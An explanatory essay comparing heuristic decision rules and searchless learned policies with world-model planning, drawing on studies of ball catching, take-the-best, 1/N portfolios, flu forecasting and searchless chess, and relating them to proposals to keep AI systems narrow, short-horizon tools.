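# Heuristic policies without world models and the case for narrow tool AI

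## What is meant by a heuristic policy, a world model, a tool and an agent

A heuristic policy chooses actions from a few cues or from stored experience, without working out what each action will lead to. Planning instead involves predicting the results of the available actions, comparing them, and choosing an action. Psychologists study this difference in people and animals, and engineers encounter it when they build robots and game-playing programs. It also matters to AI safety, because some writers propose keeping AI systems narrow, short-sighted or passive, in the hope that a system that can't look far ahead can do only limited damage.

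The standard example of a heuristic policy is the gaze heuristic, which a fielder can use to catch a high ball. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how it works. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder fixes their gaze on it, starts running, and adjusts their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The fielder could, in principle, calculate the landing point from the ball's speed, launch angle and spin, allowing for wind and air resistance, but the heuristic requires none of these quantities. If the angle stays constant while the ball drops to eye level, the horizontal distance between ball and fielder must reach zero at the same moment. Bats, birds and dragonflies hold a constant angle to their prey in much the same way.

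McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled catchers as they ran forward or backward for balls that a machine fired from 45 metres away. The catchers ran so that the tangent of their angle of gaze rose at a steady rate, rather than keeping the angle itself constant. To see why this works, take a ball in simple parabolic flight that lands after time T. At time t its height is (g/2)·t·(T − t), where g is gravitational acceleration, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v·(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent is height divided by distance, or gt/(2v), which rises at a steady rate. If the ball is going to land in front of the fielder, the rise slows, and the fielder should run forward. If it is going to pass overhead, the rise speeds up, and the fielder should run back.

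This rule gets the fielder to the ball without ever giving the landing point, and the films are consistent with this. The catchers were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover, and they ran more slowly when the machine lobbed the ball higher and it took longer to come down. If they had known where it would land, they would presumably have run there and waited.

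Researchers still disagree about whether people catch balls without predicting where they will land. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, had people chase balls in virtual reality and changed the simulated gravity by 10% in either direction. Forecasting the landing point requires a value for gravity, which a heuristic based only on visual angles does not need. People's paths fitted a predictive model better than the heuristic, even after the experimenters gave the heuristic extra free parameters. However, the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, which may have encouraged people to predict. Under normal gravity, the two models produce almost indistinguishable paths, so good performance in familiar conditions is weak evidence of how a person or machine achieves it.

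Neither reacting nor predicting is best in every situation. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher who acts optimally under uncertainty. When the catcher could watch the ball throughout, the optimal behaviour reproduced the known heuristics. Reacting is best when the catcher's model is very noisy, because its forecasts are then no better than guesses. Prediction works better when uncertainty is low and reaction time takes up a sizeable part of the task. The heuristics fail when the ball is so fast that the catcher must turn away from it and sprint.

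### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. This definition applies however the system arrives at the action, so the gaze rule and the full trajectory calculation are both policies.

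A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. The word has had some connotation of error since the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used it to explain mistakes in human judgment, but the definition here does not imply error. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) describes how well a given heuristic does in an uncertain world as an empirical question.

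A *world model* is information that lets a system predict what will follow from each available action. Zhu writes the central case as p(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the history h and the action a. Many researchers use the term more loosely, and Zhu's own broad definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. *Planning* means using a world model to compare what different actions would lead to, so the model's predictions must depend on the action. A program that learns to predict the next frame of ordinary video learns a good deal about the world, but its predictions average over whatever the people in the footage did, so on their own they offer little help in deciding what to do.

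A system's *horizon* is how far ahead, in steps or in time, it can bring about outcomes or is trained to do so. A *myopic* system is trained for, or responds to, only immediate outcomes.

A *narrow* system is competent in one domain, and a *general* system is competent in many, including new ones. The difference is a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale of generality from 0 to 5, where 0 is no ability at any task, 1 is mastery of a single game, and 5 covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

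A *tool* returns information or a product for a person to use, while an *agent* takes actions itself to pursue a goal. "Agent" is the most contested of the four terms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, including a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues excludes thermostats because it requires actions that consistently serve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works on the subject, quotes Russell and Norvig's remark that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. By that standard, a thermostat is an agent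 with almost no autonomy.

### Two senses of "model-light"

The gaze rule involves little modelling in two respects, which are easily confused. It predicts no consequences at the moment of decision. It also stores nothing about how balls fly, such as a value for gravity or drag, so it cannot be used to work out where the ball will land.

A system that stores no information about the world's dynamics cannot predict what will happen when it acts, but a system that acts without predicting may still store such information. Zhu describes a common way of training robots in which engineers fit a world model to data, train a policy on experience simulated in that model, and then run the policy directly, without planning. The policy makes no predictions when it acts, but the world model's many predictions shaped its parameters during training. Experiments are needed to find out whether predictions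 can still be recovered from those parameters.

The term "model-free" adds to the confusion because it describes only the training. Model-free learning trains a policy from rewards or examples without building an explicit world model. The policy may still learn an implicit one, and Zhu thinks effective action may often require it.

Unless qualified, the term *model-light policy* means a policy that acts from cues or stored values and predicts few or no consequences when it makes a decision. What the policy's parameters store also matters for safety. An inspector who looked only at how a system makes its choices might conclude that it has no foresight, even though its parameters hold most of what a planner would need and an engineer could later add the missing search procedure.

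### Four distinctions that come apart

A system can be model-light or model-rich, short-horizon or long-horizon, narrow or general, and a tool or an agent. These four distinctions are logically independent, and ordinary systems already mix them, so they don't form a single scale from simple gadgets to dangerous minds.

| System | Predicts consequences when it decides? | Horizon | Breadth | Role |
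|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Short | Narrow | Agent, barely |
| Trading bot that follows a price cue | No | Short | Narrow | Agent |
| Route planner | Yes | Long: the whole journey | Narrow | Tool |
| Protein-structure predictor | No | Short: one answer | Narrow | Tool |
| Chess network that does not search | No | Long: the end of the game | Narrow | Agent if it plays, tool if it advises |
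| Coding agent | Partly | Long | Fairly general | Agent |
| General predictor that never acts | Only if a user asks about an action | Short in training | General | Tool |

The route planner is the clearest counterexample to the single scale. It has a world model (a map with travel times) and compares thousands of possible sequences of turns, but it poses very little danger because it only returns a route, and a person drives. The chess network is the opposite case. It scores the moves available from the current position without considering the replies, but its training rewards moves that lead to a win perhaps forty moves later, so it is model-light with a long horizon. A controller that simulates only the next second of a robot's movement, takes one step and then recalculates would be model-rich with a short horizon.

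One AI system can have more agency than another and still be narrower. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, a Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while the original ChatGPT scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality.

The protein-structure predictor is harder to place in the table. It holds a lot of information about molecules, but it takes no actions whose consequences it could predict. A chemist might still use it to predict what shape a protein would take if she altered the sequence, then try another alteration and compare the results. The chemist and the program together form a system that plans, although the program alone does not.

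The same thing happens on a larger scale with a general predictor. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which is supposed to explain and predict without goals of its own, belongs in this row. Zhu points out that the text used to train language models is full of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can also teach a model which consequences tend to follow which actions. A user can then ask what would happen after different steps and choose between them. If a scaffold (ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to other programs) sends the model these questions and carries out the choice, the combination is an agent, even though the predictor is unchanged. Coding agents have roughly this structure. They also use trial and error, editing the program, running the tests and reading the error messages, so they don't have to predict the result.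 "Tool" and "agent" therefore describe a whole arrangement of software and people, and a developer can turn one into the other without retraining the model.

The thermostat and the trading bot have nearly identical entries in the table, but a faulty trading bot can lose a fortune before anyone notices. How much a system can affect is a separate property, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call "efficacy". They give 1 to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can change only the result of a game, and 4 to the Waymo car.

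These properties are logically independent, but they may not be independent in practice. According to one theorem, an agent that can reach a wide enough range of distant goals must contain a world model. If that holds for the systems people build, some logically possible combinations of these properties cannot occur at high levels of skill.

### The restriction strategy

The restriction strategy is the proposal to make AI safer by limiting it to narrow, short-horizon or non-agentic systems. It does not require those systems to be model-light. A route planner, for example, is narrow and non-agentic, though perhaps not short-horizon, and it works by planning. The evidence on heuristics is indirectly relevant to the strategy because it helps to show how much a system can achieve without foresight, and whether foresight develops in training when developers did not aim for it.

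Keep The Future Human, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, is one of the fuller statements of the idea. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls for closing the "gates" to smarter-than-human AI that is both autonomous and general-purpose, and for building tools instead. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* uses "Tool AI" somewhat more broadly than the definitions above. It includes an auction bidding bot, which would count as a narrow agent under those stricter definitions because it acts on its own. Aguirre wants to avoid combining high autonomy, high generality and high capability in one system.

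Any version of the strategy needs four premises.

1. *Restricted systems are capable enough to be worth having.* Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little", since narrow systems are already superhuman at tasks such as games and scientific prediction, though he grants that cures for diseases would take longer. It would count against this premise if much of the valuable work turned out to need breadth, long horizons or autonomy that people using restricted systems could not match at a bearable cost.

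2. *Restricted systems are much less likely to cause catastrophe.* Holden Karnofsky argued for tools over agents on these grounds as early as 2012, and Aguirre's comparison is between a chainsaw and a pet tiger: neither is safe, but only the tiger is dangerous by nature. The premise fails if restricted systems, through misuse or through goals that emerge despite the restriction, lead to disaster about as often as unrestricted ones would.

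3. *Developers can specify the restriction and build it in.* For systems with any autonomy Aguirre asks for a guarantee, by which he means a number for the probability of something happening and a reason to believe the number. A system that passed every available test of narrowness or short-sightedness, and then proved general or far-sighted in use, would be strong evidence against it.

4. *Developers and states will keep to the restriction although it costs them.* Aguirre calls Tool AI "probably manageable" on condition that there is "will and coordination", and in a later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, he adds liability, limits on access and international cooperation. What would tell against this premise is a record of companies or governments dropping such limits once a rival gained by ignoring them.

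All four premises have to hold for the same restriction, so an argument that shows one kind of system is useful and a different kind is safe does not defend the strategy. This is difficult because a change that supports one premise can weaken another. Letting a coding tool run unattended for a week makes it more useful, which supports the first premise but weakens the second. Requiring a person to approve every step strengthens the second but weakens the fourth, because each developer then has more to gain by cheating.

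## When simple decision rules match or beat statistical models

Since the 1970s, psychologists and forecasters have compared simple decision rules with statistical models that use more of the available information, and the simple rules have done better surprisingly often. These results bear on the first premise of the restriction strategy, that restricted systems are useful enough. But most of the comparisons test only prediction. For example, researchers use a rule to guess which of two cities is larger, and nobody acts on the guess. Such a test can show how much ignoring information reduces accuracy, but not how much worse a system does when it acts without predicting the results. A study of investment rules, discussed below, comes closer to testing that.

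### Take-the-best and equal weights

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things ranks higher on some measure, using cues with yes-or-no values. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, describe three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the best.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two things differ.
3. Choose the one that this cue favours. If no cue separates them, guess.

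A cue's validity is the proportion of right answers that come from judging by that cue alone, among all pairs that differ on it. It equals C/(C + W), where C is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones.

The first study of the rule used the task of judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Here is a similar comparison, with imaginary cities and illustrative validities.

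| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | Yes | No |
| Stop on the intercity rail network | 0.78 | No | Yes |
| University | 0.71 | No | Yes |

Neither city is the capital, so the first cue doesn't help. Only A has a top-league team, so the person chooses A without looking up the railway or the university.

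An equal-weight model, also called tallying, counts the cues in favour of each city and picks the city with more. Here it would pick B, by two cues to one. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, uses past data to estimate how much each cue should count, then adds up the weighted cues.

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that models with equal weights predict almost as well as models with regression weights, and sometimes better. Dawes's 1979 paper called the equal-weight models "improper". Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* recounts that they also beat clinicians' judgment. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, distinguished members of Dawes's audiences told him the results were impossible. The early tests were slightly unfair, because only regression was tested on cases that had not been used to fit it.

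### The contest over 20 environments

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this imbalance in a contest that they published in 1999. They collected 20 real datasets on subjects such as school dropout rates and the fertility of fish, ten of them from a textbook on regression. Every task was a comparison between two things, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from one half of the data, and the experimenters then tested it on the other half. These are the averages across all 20:

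| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the cases used to fit it and worst on new ones. The margins are small (guessing would score 50%), but they contradict what experts expected. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the result, they usually said take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

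Regression is a fairly weak benchmark by modern standards. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best on the German cities with a three-layer neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that compare each new case with stored examples. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the training data covered up to 40% of the cities, and did worse when it covered more. However, Chater's team had left the training cities in the test, which favours methods that memorise. Brighton reran the comparison in 2006 with those cities removed from the test, and take-the-best outperformed the other methods at every sample size.

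### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose many researchers each draw a sample from the same population and fit the same kind of model to it. Bias is the gap between their average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely their predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. A flexible model usually has low bias because it can take on nearly any shape, but high variance because it also fits the random variation in its sample.

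Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an imaginary town whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They fitted curves of different complexity to samples of 30 noisy readings. A quadratic made better predictions than a polynomial of degree 10, even though a quadratic can't follow a cubic and is therefore biased. The degree-10 polynomial can follow a cubic exactly, so it has no bias, but its shape changes a great deal from one sample to the next.

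An equal-weight model has little variance because it learns only each cue's direction. Take-the-best also learns an order of cues, but it estimates each cue's validity separately and ignores any overlap between cues. This seems to explain its advantage. Brighton tested a version that recalculates each cue's validity to allow for the cues that come before it. This version fit past data better, but on new cities its accuracy fell to the level of the more complex methods.

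### When one cue is enough

A rule with low variance can still fail badly if its bias is large. Take-the-best has no more bias than a linear model when the cue weights fall steeply enough. Suppose the best linear model gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. A city with only the first cue scores 8, and a city with all the others scores 7. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, and take-the-best always gives the same answer as the linear model.

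With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the linear model and take-the-best can disagree. A city with only the first cue scores 4 and a city with only the second and third scores 5, so take-the-best picks the first city and the linear model picks the second. Weights are called noncompensatory when no combination of lower-ranked cues can outweigh a higher-ranked one.

Even when the weights fall less steeply, the two methods agree on many pairs. They agree under dominance, where one city is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. They also agree under cumulative dominance, where one city's running count of cues, starting with the top cue, is never behind the other's and is ahead at some point. For instance, a city with the first and third cues has running counts of 1, 1, 2, 2, while a city with the second and fourth has 0, 1, 1, 2. Any weights that keep the cues in this order favour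 the first city.

Özgür Şimşek checked how often pairs have one of these properties in 51 real datasets from biology, business, economics, medicine and other fields. Wang and colleagues report that in the median dataset 90% of pairs had one, and 97% after Şimşek reduced every cue to a yes or no. This helps to explain the small margins in the 20-environment contest. If sensible methods agree on nine pairs out of ten, their scores can differ only on the tenth, where a heuristic's lower variance can be enough to win. It also makes these contests a fairly easy test of a rule's ability to handle conflicting evidence.

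Researchers in this tradition call a heuristic *ecologically rational* to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment. On this view, a rule such as take-the-best can be judged only in relation to a particular environment. Take-the-best does well when the cues differ a lot in quality or largely repeat each other. Equal weights do well when even the best linear model explains no more than half of the variation, there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues are correlated.

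### Splitting money equally

The best-known test of a decision heuristic comes from finance. An investor who follows the 1/N rule splits their money equally among N assets. The main alternative is mean-variance optimisation, for which the economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize. It uses estimates of each asset's average return, volatility and correlation with the others to predict the return and risk of every possible portfolio, and selects the best. This is a simple form of planning in which the world model is a statistical summary of the market.

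In *1/N*, a 2006 working paper that became a much-cited article in 2009, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared an equal split across assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns, and found that none of the models consistently did better. Each month, a model estimated its inputs from the previous 120 months and chose a portfolio, and the researchers recorded its return over the following month. They judged performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation.

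"Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" reports that, for US industry sectors, the optimal portfolio chosen with perfect hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, twice the equal split's 0.19. When the optimiser had to rely on past data, the ratio was 0.08, so estimation error more than cancelled the potential gain from optimising.

A small example shows why the error does so much damage. If two assets both have a true expected return of 8% a year, equal volatility and a correlation of 0.99, the optimal portfolio puts half in each. But an investor might overestimate the first return by one percentage point, at 9%. With equal volatilities, each asset's optimal share is proportional to its own expected return minus 0.99 times the other's. That gives 9 − 7.92 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 8.91 = −0.91 for the second. Dividing both by their sum, 0.17, gives a portfolio with 635% of the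 investor's wealth in the first asset, financed by selling short 535% of their wealth in the second.

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with inputs typical of the US stock market, basic mean-variance optimisation needs about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split across 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50. The optimiser with the best Sharpe ratio aimed only to minimise risk and could not sell short. It did better by ignoring expected returns, its least reliable information.

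Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame optimisation's poor results on the inputs rather than the method. Collins's review of the dispute, *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, gives their example from February 2009, just after the financial crisis, when the S&P 500 had returned −5.66% over the previous 60 months and bonds about 3%. Extrapolating from that window implies that shares will keep losing money. No sensible investor would believe that, because nobody would then have a reason to hold shares. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when expected returns came from longer samples or were invented but plausible. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that modest forecasting ability is enough to make optimisation worthwhile.

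This is a good objection to the claim that planning doesn't help investors. It is harder to say how much planning helps in practice, because anyone who picks "plausible" inputs for a historical test already knows roughly what happened. Collins cites 2018 work by Hsu and colleagues, which found that most of the reported advantage of optimised portfolios disappears after correcting for researchers' freedom to try many methods and publish the successful ones.

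Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset, but more of them beat it on at least one. Simple mean-variance optimisation had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for the equal split on a dataset of 24 stock portfolios, but 0.06 against 0.22 on industry portfolios. Planning with a poor world model can evidently be worse than not planning, but the 1/N rule alone is not enough to determine whether that is true in a given case.

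### Forecasting flu from one number

Google Flu Trends estimated current flu levels in the United States from people's web searches. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them to predict the percentage of doctor visits related to flu. In its first test, on data from 2007 and 2008, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The system then missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and the engineers responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google closed it in 2015.

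Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends' whole record, from March 2007 to August 2015, with a rule that uses only last week's percentage of doctor visits that were flu-related and predicts the same percentage for this week. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

The CDC revises its figures, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first release of last week's number. With those first releases, the rule's average error rises to 0.27 points and Google's to 0.42. For scale, a forecast of zero every week would have been off by 1.94. A regression with two parameters, applied to the same single number, did slightly better than the rule, at 0.24. These errors don't reflect one advantage of the Google system, which updated its estimate daily. The rule's forecast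 arrives when the week is nearly over, because the CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. The Google model had learned a winter pattern for flu, but swine flu came in summer. News coverage also led healthy people to search for flu symptoms, which changed what the searches meant. Poor maintenance may have mattered as well. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) presents Google Flu Trends as a model that nobody kept up to date, with one badly documented update in 2009, although Katsikopoulos and colleagues list further updates in 2013 and 2014. But the obvious problem is that the system didn't use the CDC's latest figure until its last update, in 2014. That figure turned out to be more informative than all the searches. A complex model that had included it from the start might have done better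 than both Google's model and the simple rule.

The economist Jennifer Castle makes this point more generally in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2021), arguing that the rule won because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity was incidental. Suppose that flu visits vary around a steady average μ, which suddenly moves to μ*. A model fitted to the old data will be off by about μ* − μ every week until someone refits it. A forecast that repeats last week's figure is off by that amount once, and is then right on average. When the average stays the same, though, repeating last week's figure also repeats its random error, so the variance of the forecast error is twice what it would be if the forecast were μ. Castle notes that complex models can be built to adapt too, and that a highly complex one won the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting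 methods.

She also points out that the rule is useless during exponential growth. If cases double every week, its forecast will be half the true figure. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) respond with a second rule, which predicts that this week's change will equal last week's. If cases go from 1 to 2 to 4, it forecasts 3 for the last week, which is closer than the original rule's 2 but still too low. On the flu data, the new rule had a slightly smaller average error than the original, but a larger one in percentage terms.

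Managers at an airline and a clothing firm used a similar rule, assuming that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not buy again. In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim tested this rule against a standard statistical model of customer behaviour. The rule misclassified about 23% of the airline's customers and the model about 27%. For the clothing firm the figures were 17% and 25%, and for an online CD shop the two methods tied.

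### Where the rules fail

The advantage of heuristics shrinks as data accumulate. More data reduce a flexible model's variance but not a heuristic's bias, so the model usually performs better eventually. The amount of data it needs can be very large, as the 500-year estimate suggests, or fairly small. In simulations of yes-or-no decisions that Wang and colleagues describe, models that try to find the optimal cut-off needed about 500 training cases to catch up with short decision trees.

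Take-the-best also fails where several moderate considerations should outweigh one strong one, as with the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Choosing a flat is presumably like this for most people, because a better location doesn't decide the choice if the other flat is cheaper, quieter and larger. When cues are similar in quality, a variant that chooses an option only after two cues favour it tends to do better.

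A change in the environment can hurt simple rules as well as statistical models. A flu forecast based on last week's figure adjusts by itself, but take-the-best orders its cues using past data, and the nine-month limit came from managers' experience. If the airline's customers switched from several short trips a year to one long holiday, the limit would classify most of them as inactive, and nothing in the rule would reveal the mistake.

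An opponent who knows the rule can cause such a change deliberately. Wang and colleagues describe a tree of three questions for soldiers at a checkpoint who must decide whether an approaching car carries a suicide attacker. Its designers estimated from records of 1,060 incidents in Afghanistan that it could have cut the 204 civilian casualties by more than 60%. The attackers in those incidents did not know about the tree. An attacker who did could try to arrange the answers that make a car seem harmless, and three answers are fairly easy to arrange. However, being predictable does not always do much damage. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is about as predictable as a policy can be. In a game of known length, an opponent who knows about it gains most by cooperating until the final round and then defecting, so tit-for-tat is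 exploited only in that round.

Castle observes that a rule based on last week's figure can't be used to compare policies. A health minister who wants to know how closing schools would affect a flu outbreak needs at least a rough model of how flu spreads.

### Who chooses the rule?

Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), challenge the idea that ignoring information is ever an advantage in itself. They start with a regression that has a prior, which is an assumption about the weights made before seeing any data. With a weak prior, the result is ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, the data affect the weights less, and in the limit one kind of prior produces equal weights and another produces take-the-best. In all their simulations, models with priors of intermediate strength predicted best. On this account, heuristics succeed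 because they contain good assumptions about the environment, and a method that applied the same assumptions less rigidly would do better.

Lee and Cummins made an earlier proposal of this sort, treating take-the-best and linear models as two settings of one general process. Wang and colleagues reply that any model is a special case of something more general, and that generalising is progress only if the general model is specific enough to be tested. This objection seems fair against a model with many free settings, but it has less force against Parpart, Jones and Love, whose intermediate models were specific and did better in tests.

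The neural network in Chater's contest had to learn about cities from scratch. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes a network that was instead trained on millions of artificial tables, so it brings general expectations about data to any new table. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it beat standard machine-learning methods that had been tuned for hours. The comparison did not include take-the-best, so it is not a direct test. But if a general system can acquire good priors in training, scarce data is a weaker reason than it used to be to prefer a narrow rule.

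A further objection is that somebody has to pick the right heuristic for each situation, which may require the knowledge that the heuristic does without. Even the 1/N rule requires a choice of N. Collins asks whether an investor with two bonds and three stocks should split the money into two equal parts or five. Theory doesn't always predict the best heuristic either. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an environment with uncorrelated cues and noncompensatory weights, where take-the-best has no bias and should excel, but a version that orders the cues in a more elaborate way still beat it.

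Defenders reply that several strategies often perform about equally well, so a rough choice will do, and that people can learn which rules work from experience or from each other. Wang and colleagues concede that research on how people learn this has made little progress.

Where engineers choose the rule, they can do the difficult work in advance. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a decision tree that sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk. A doctor checks whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was under 91, then whether the patient is older than 62.5, and then whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. The tree takes seconds to apply and is more accurate than some complex statistical methods. No doctor would have guessed the cut-offs, which came from a computer program that searched through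 patient records. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that building such trees can take a lot of computation.

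## Learned policies that act without looking ahead, and where they break

Like the heart-attack tree, a learned policy is quick to use because the slow computation happens in advance. Training may take months, but the policy can then choose an action in a fraction of a second.

### Stored values against planning

The simplest policy of this kind is a table of values. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B, and its past trips have given A a value of 10 and B a value of 8. It always takes the route with the higher value. After each trip, it moves that route's value part of the way towards the latest result:

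new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Now a landslide blocks route A, so a trip along it yields 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first failed trip lowers A's value from 10 to 9, the second to 8.1 and the third to 7.29. A's value is then below B's for the first time, so the robot switches after three wasted trips. A robot that plans with a map would switch as soon as someone told it about the landslide.

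A higher learning rate shortens the delay but makes the values more sensitive to luck. At a rate of 0.5, a single failed trip cuts A's value to 5. If results vary randomly around a steady average with variance σ², the stored value eventually fluctuates with variance σ² × α/(2 − α), where α is the learning rate. That is about 5% of σ² when α is 0.1 and 33% when α is 0.5. The flu forecasts involved a similar trade-off between adapting quickly and ignoring noise.

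After switching to B, a robot using the table will never discover that A has reopened unless its programmers make it try the worse-looking route now and then. The table's values also apply to only one destination, so if the customer moves, the table is useless, while a map would still work. But the table doesn't require a map, and a planner with a wrong map can keep making the same mistake.

Most real problems involve too many situations for a table, so engineers train a neural network to estimate the values or output actions directly.

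### Reactive robots

Some robots also work without stored values. In the 1980s, a typical mobile robot built a map from its sensor readings, planned a path and then moved, often very slowly. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without representation*, that robots often do better when they use the world as its own model, looking again instead of consulting a stored description.

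Brooks built his robots' control systems in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from anything the sonar detected, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Herbert, another robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, with no signal from the can-finding program that a can was within reach.

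These robots coped well with people walking about because they had no map that could go out of date. Early Roomba vacuum cleaners, made by a company Brooks co-founded, worked in a similar way. But a robot with no memory of places can't return to the office where it found cans yesterday, and nobody has built a good chess player out of reflexes like Herbert's.

### Chess without search

Chess was long the standard example of a task that requires looking ahead. It is also a convenient test, because engineers can remove the search from a chess program and measure how much worse it plays.

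Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess without search by copying the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 8,900 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the estimates. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the highest, without examining the opponent's replies.

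The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz (very fast) games on Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data. But the network was rated only 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games, and online blitz ratings are well above over-the-board ratings.

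In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between chess programs, their network earned an Elo rating of 2299, and the Stockfish version used to train it earned 2711. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by playing itself, was rated 2292 when it played its network's first choice and 2858 when it ran 400 simulations per move. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should score about 64% of the points, and a player rated 400 points higher about 91%. Leela without search should score about 4% against Leela with search.

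Searchless networks have improved since then. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one on games that Leela had played against itself with search. It reached 2374 on the same scale, using about a fiftieth of the computation per move. A second version, which evaluates the position after each legal move, reached 2466, although this amounts to looking one move ahead. Search was still useful. When the team put the new network into the full Leela engine, the engine gained over 100 points and beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

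The remaining weakness is clearest in long forced sequences. Miłosz and colleagues gave the Chessformer network positions with a forced checkmate and counted a success only if every move it chose kept the mate available. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Part of the decline occurs because a longer mate requires more correct moves in a row, but the first move also seems harder to find. A correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four, and the network solved 77.2% of mates in four. If the positions it reached this way were about as hard as the mates in four it was tested on, it found the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). The same calculation gives 94% for a mate in three.

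Training the network further on the same kind of puzzle is a poor remedy. When Miłosz and colleagues tuned it on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a broad set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points.

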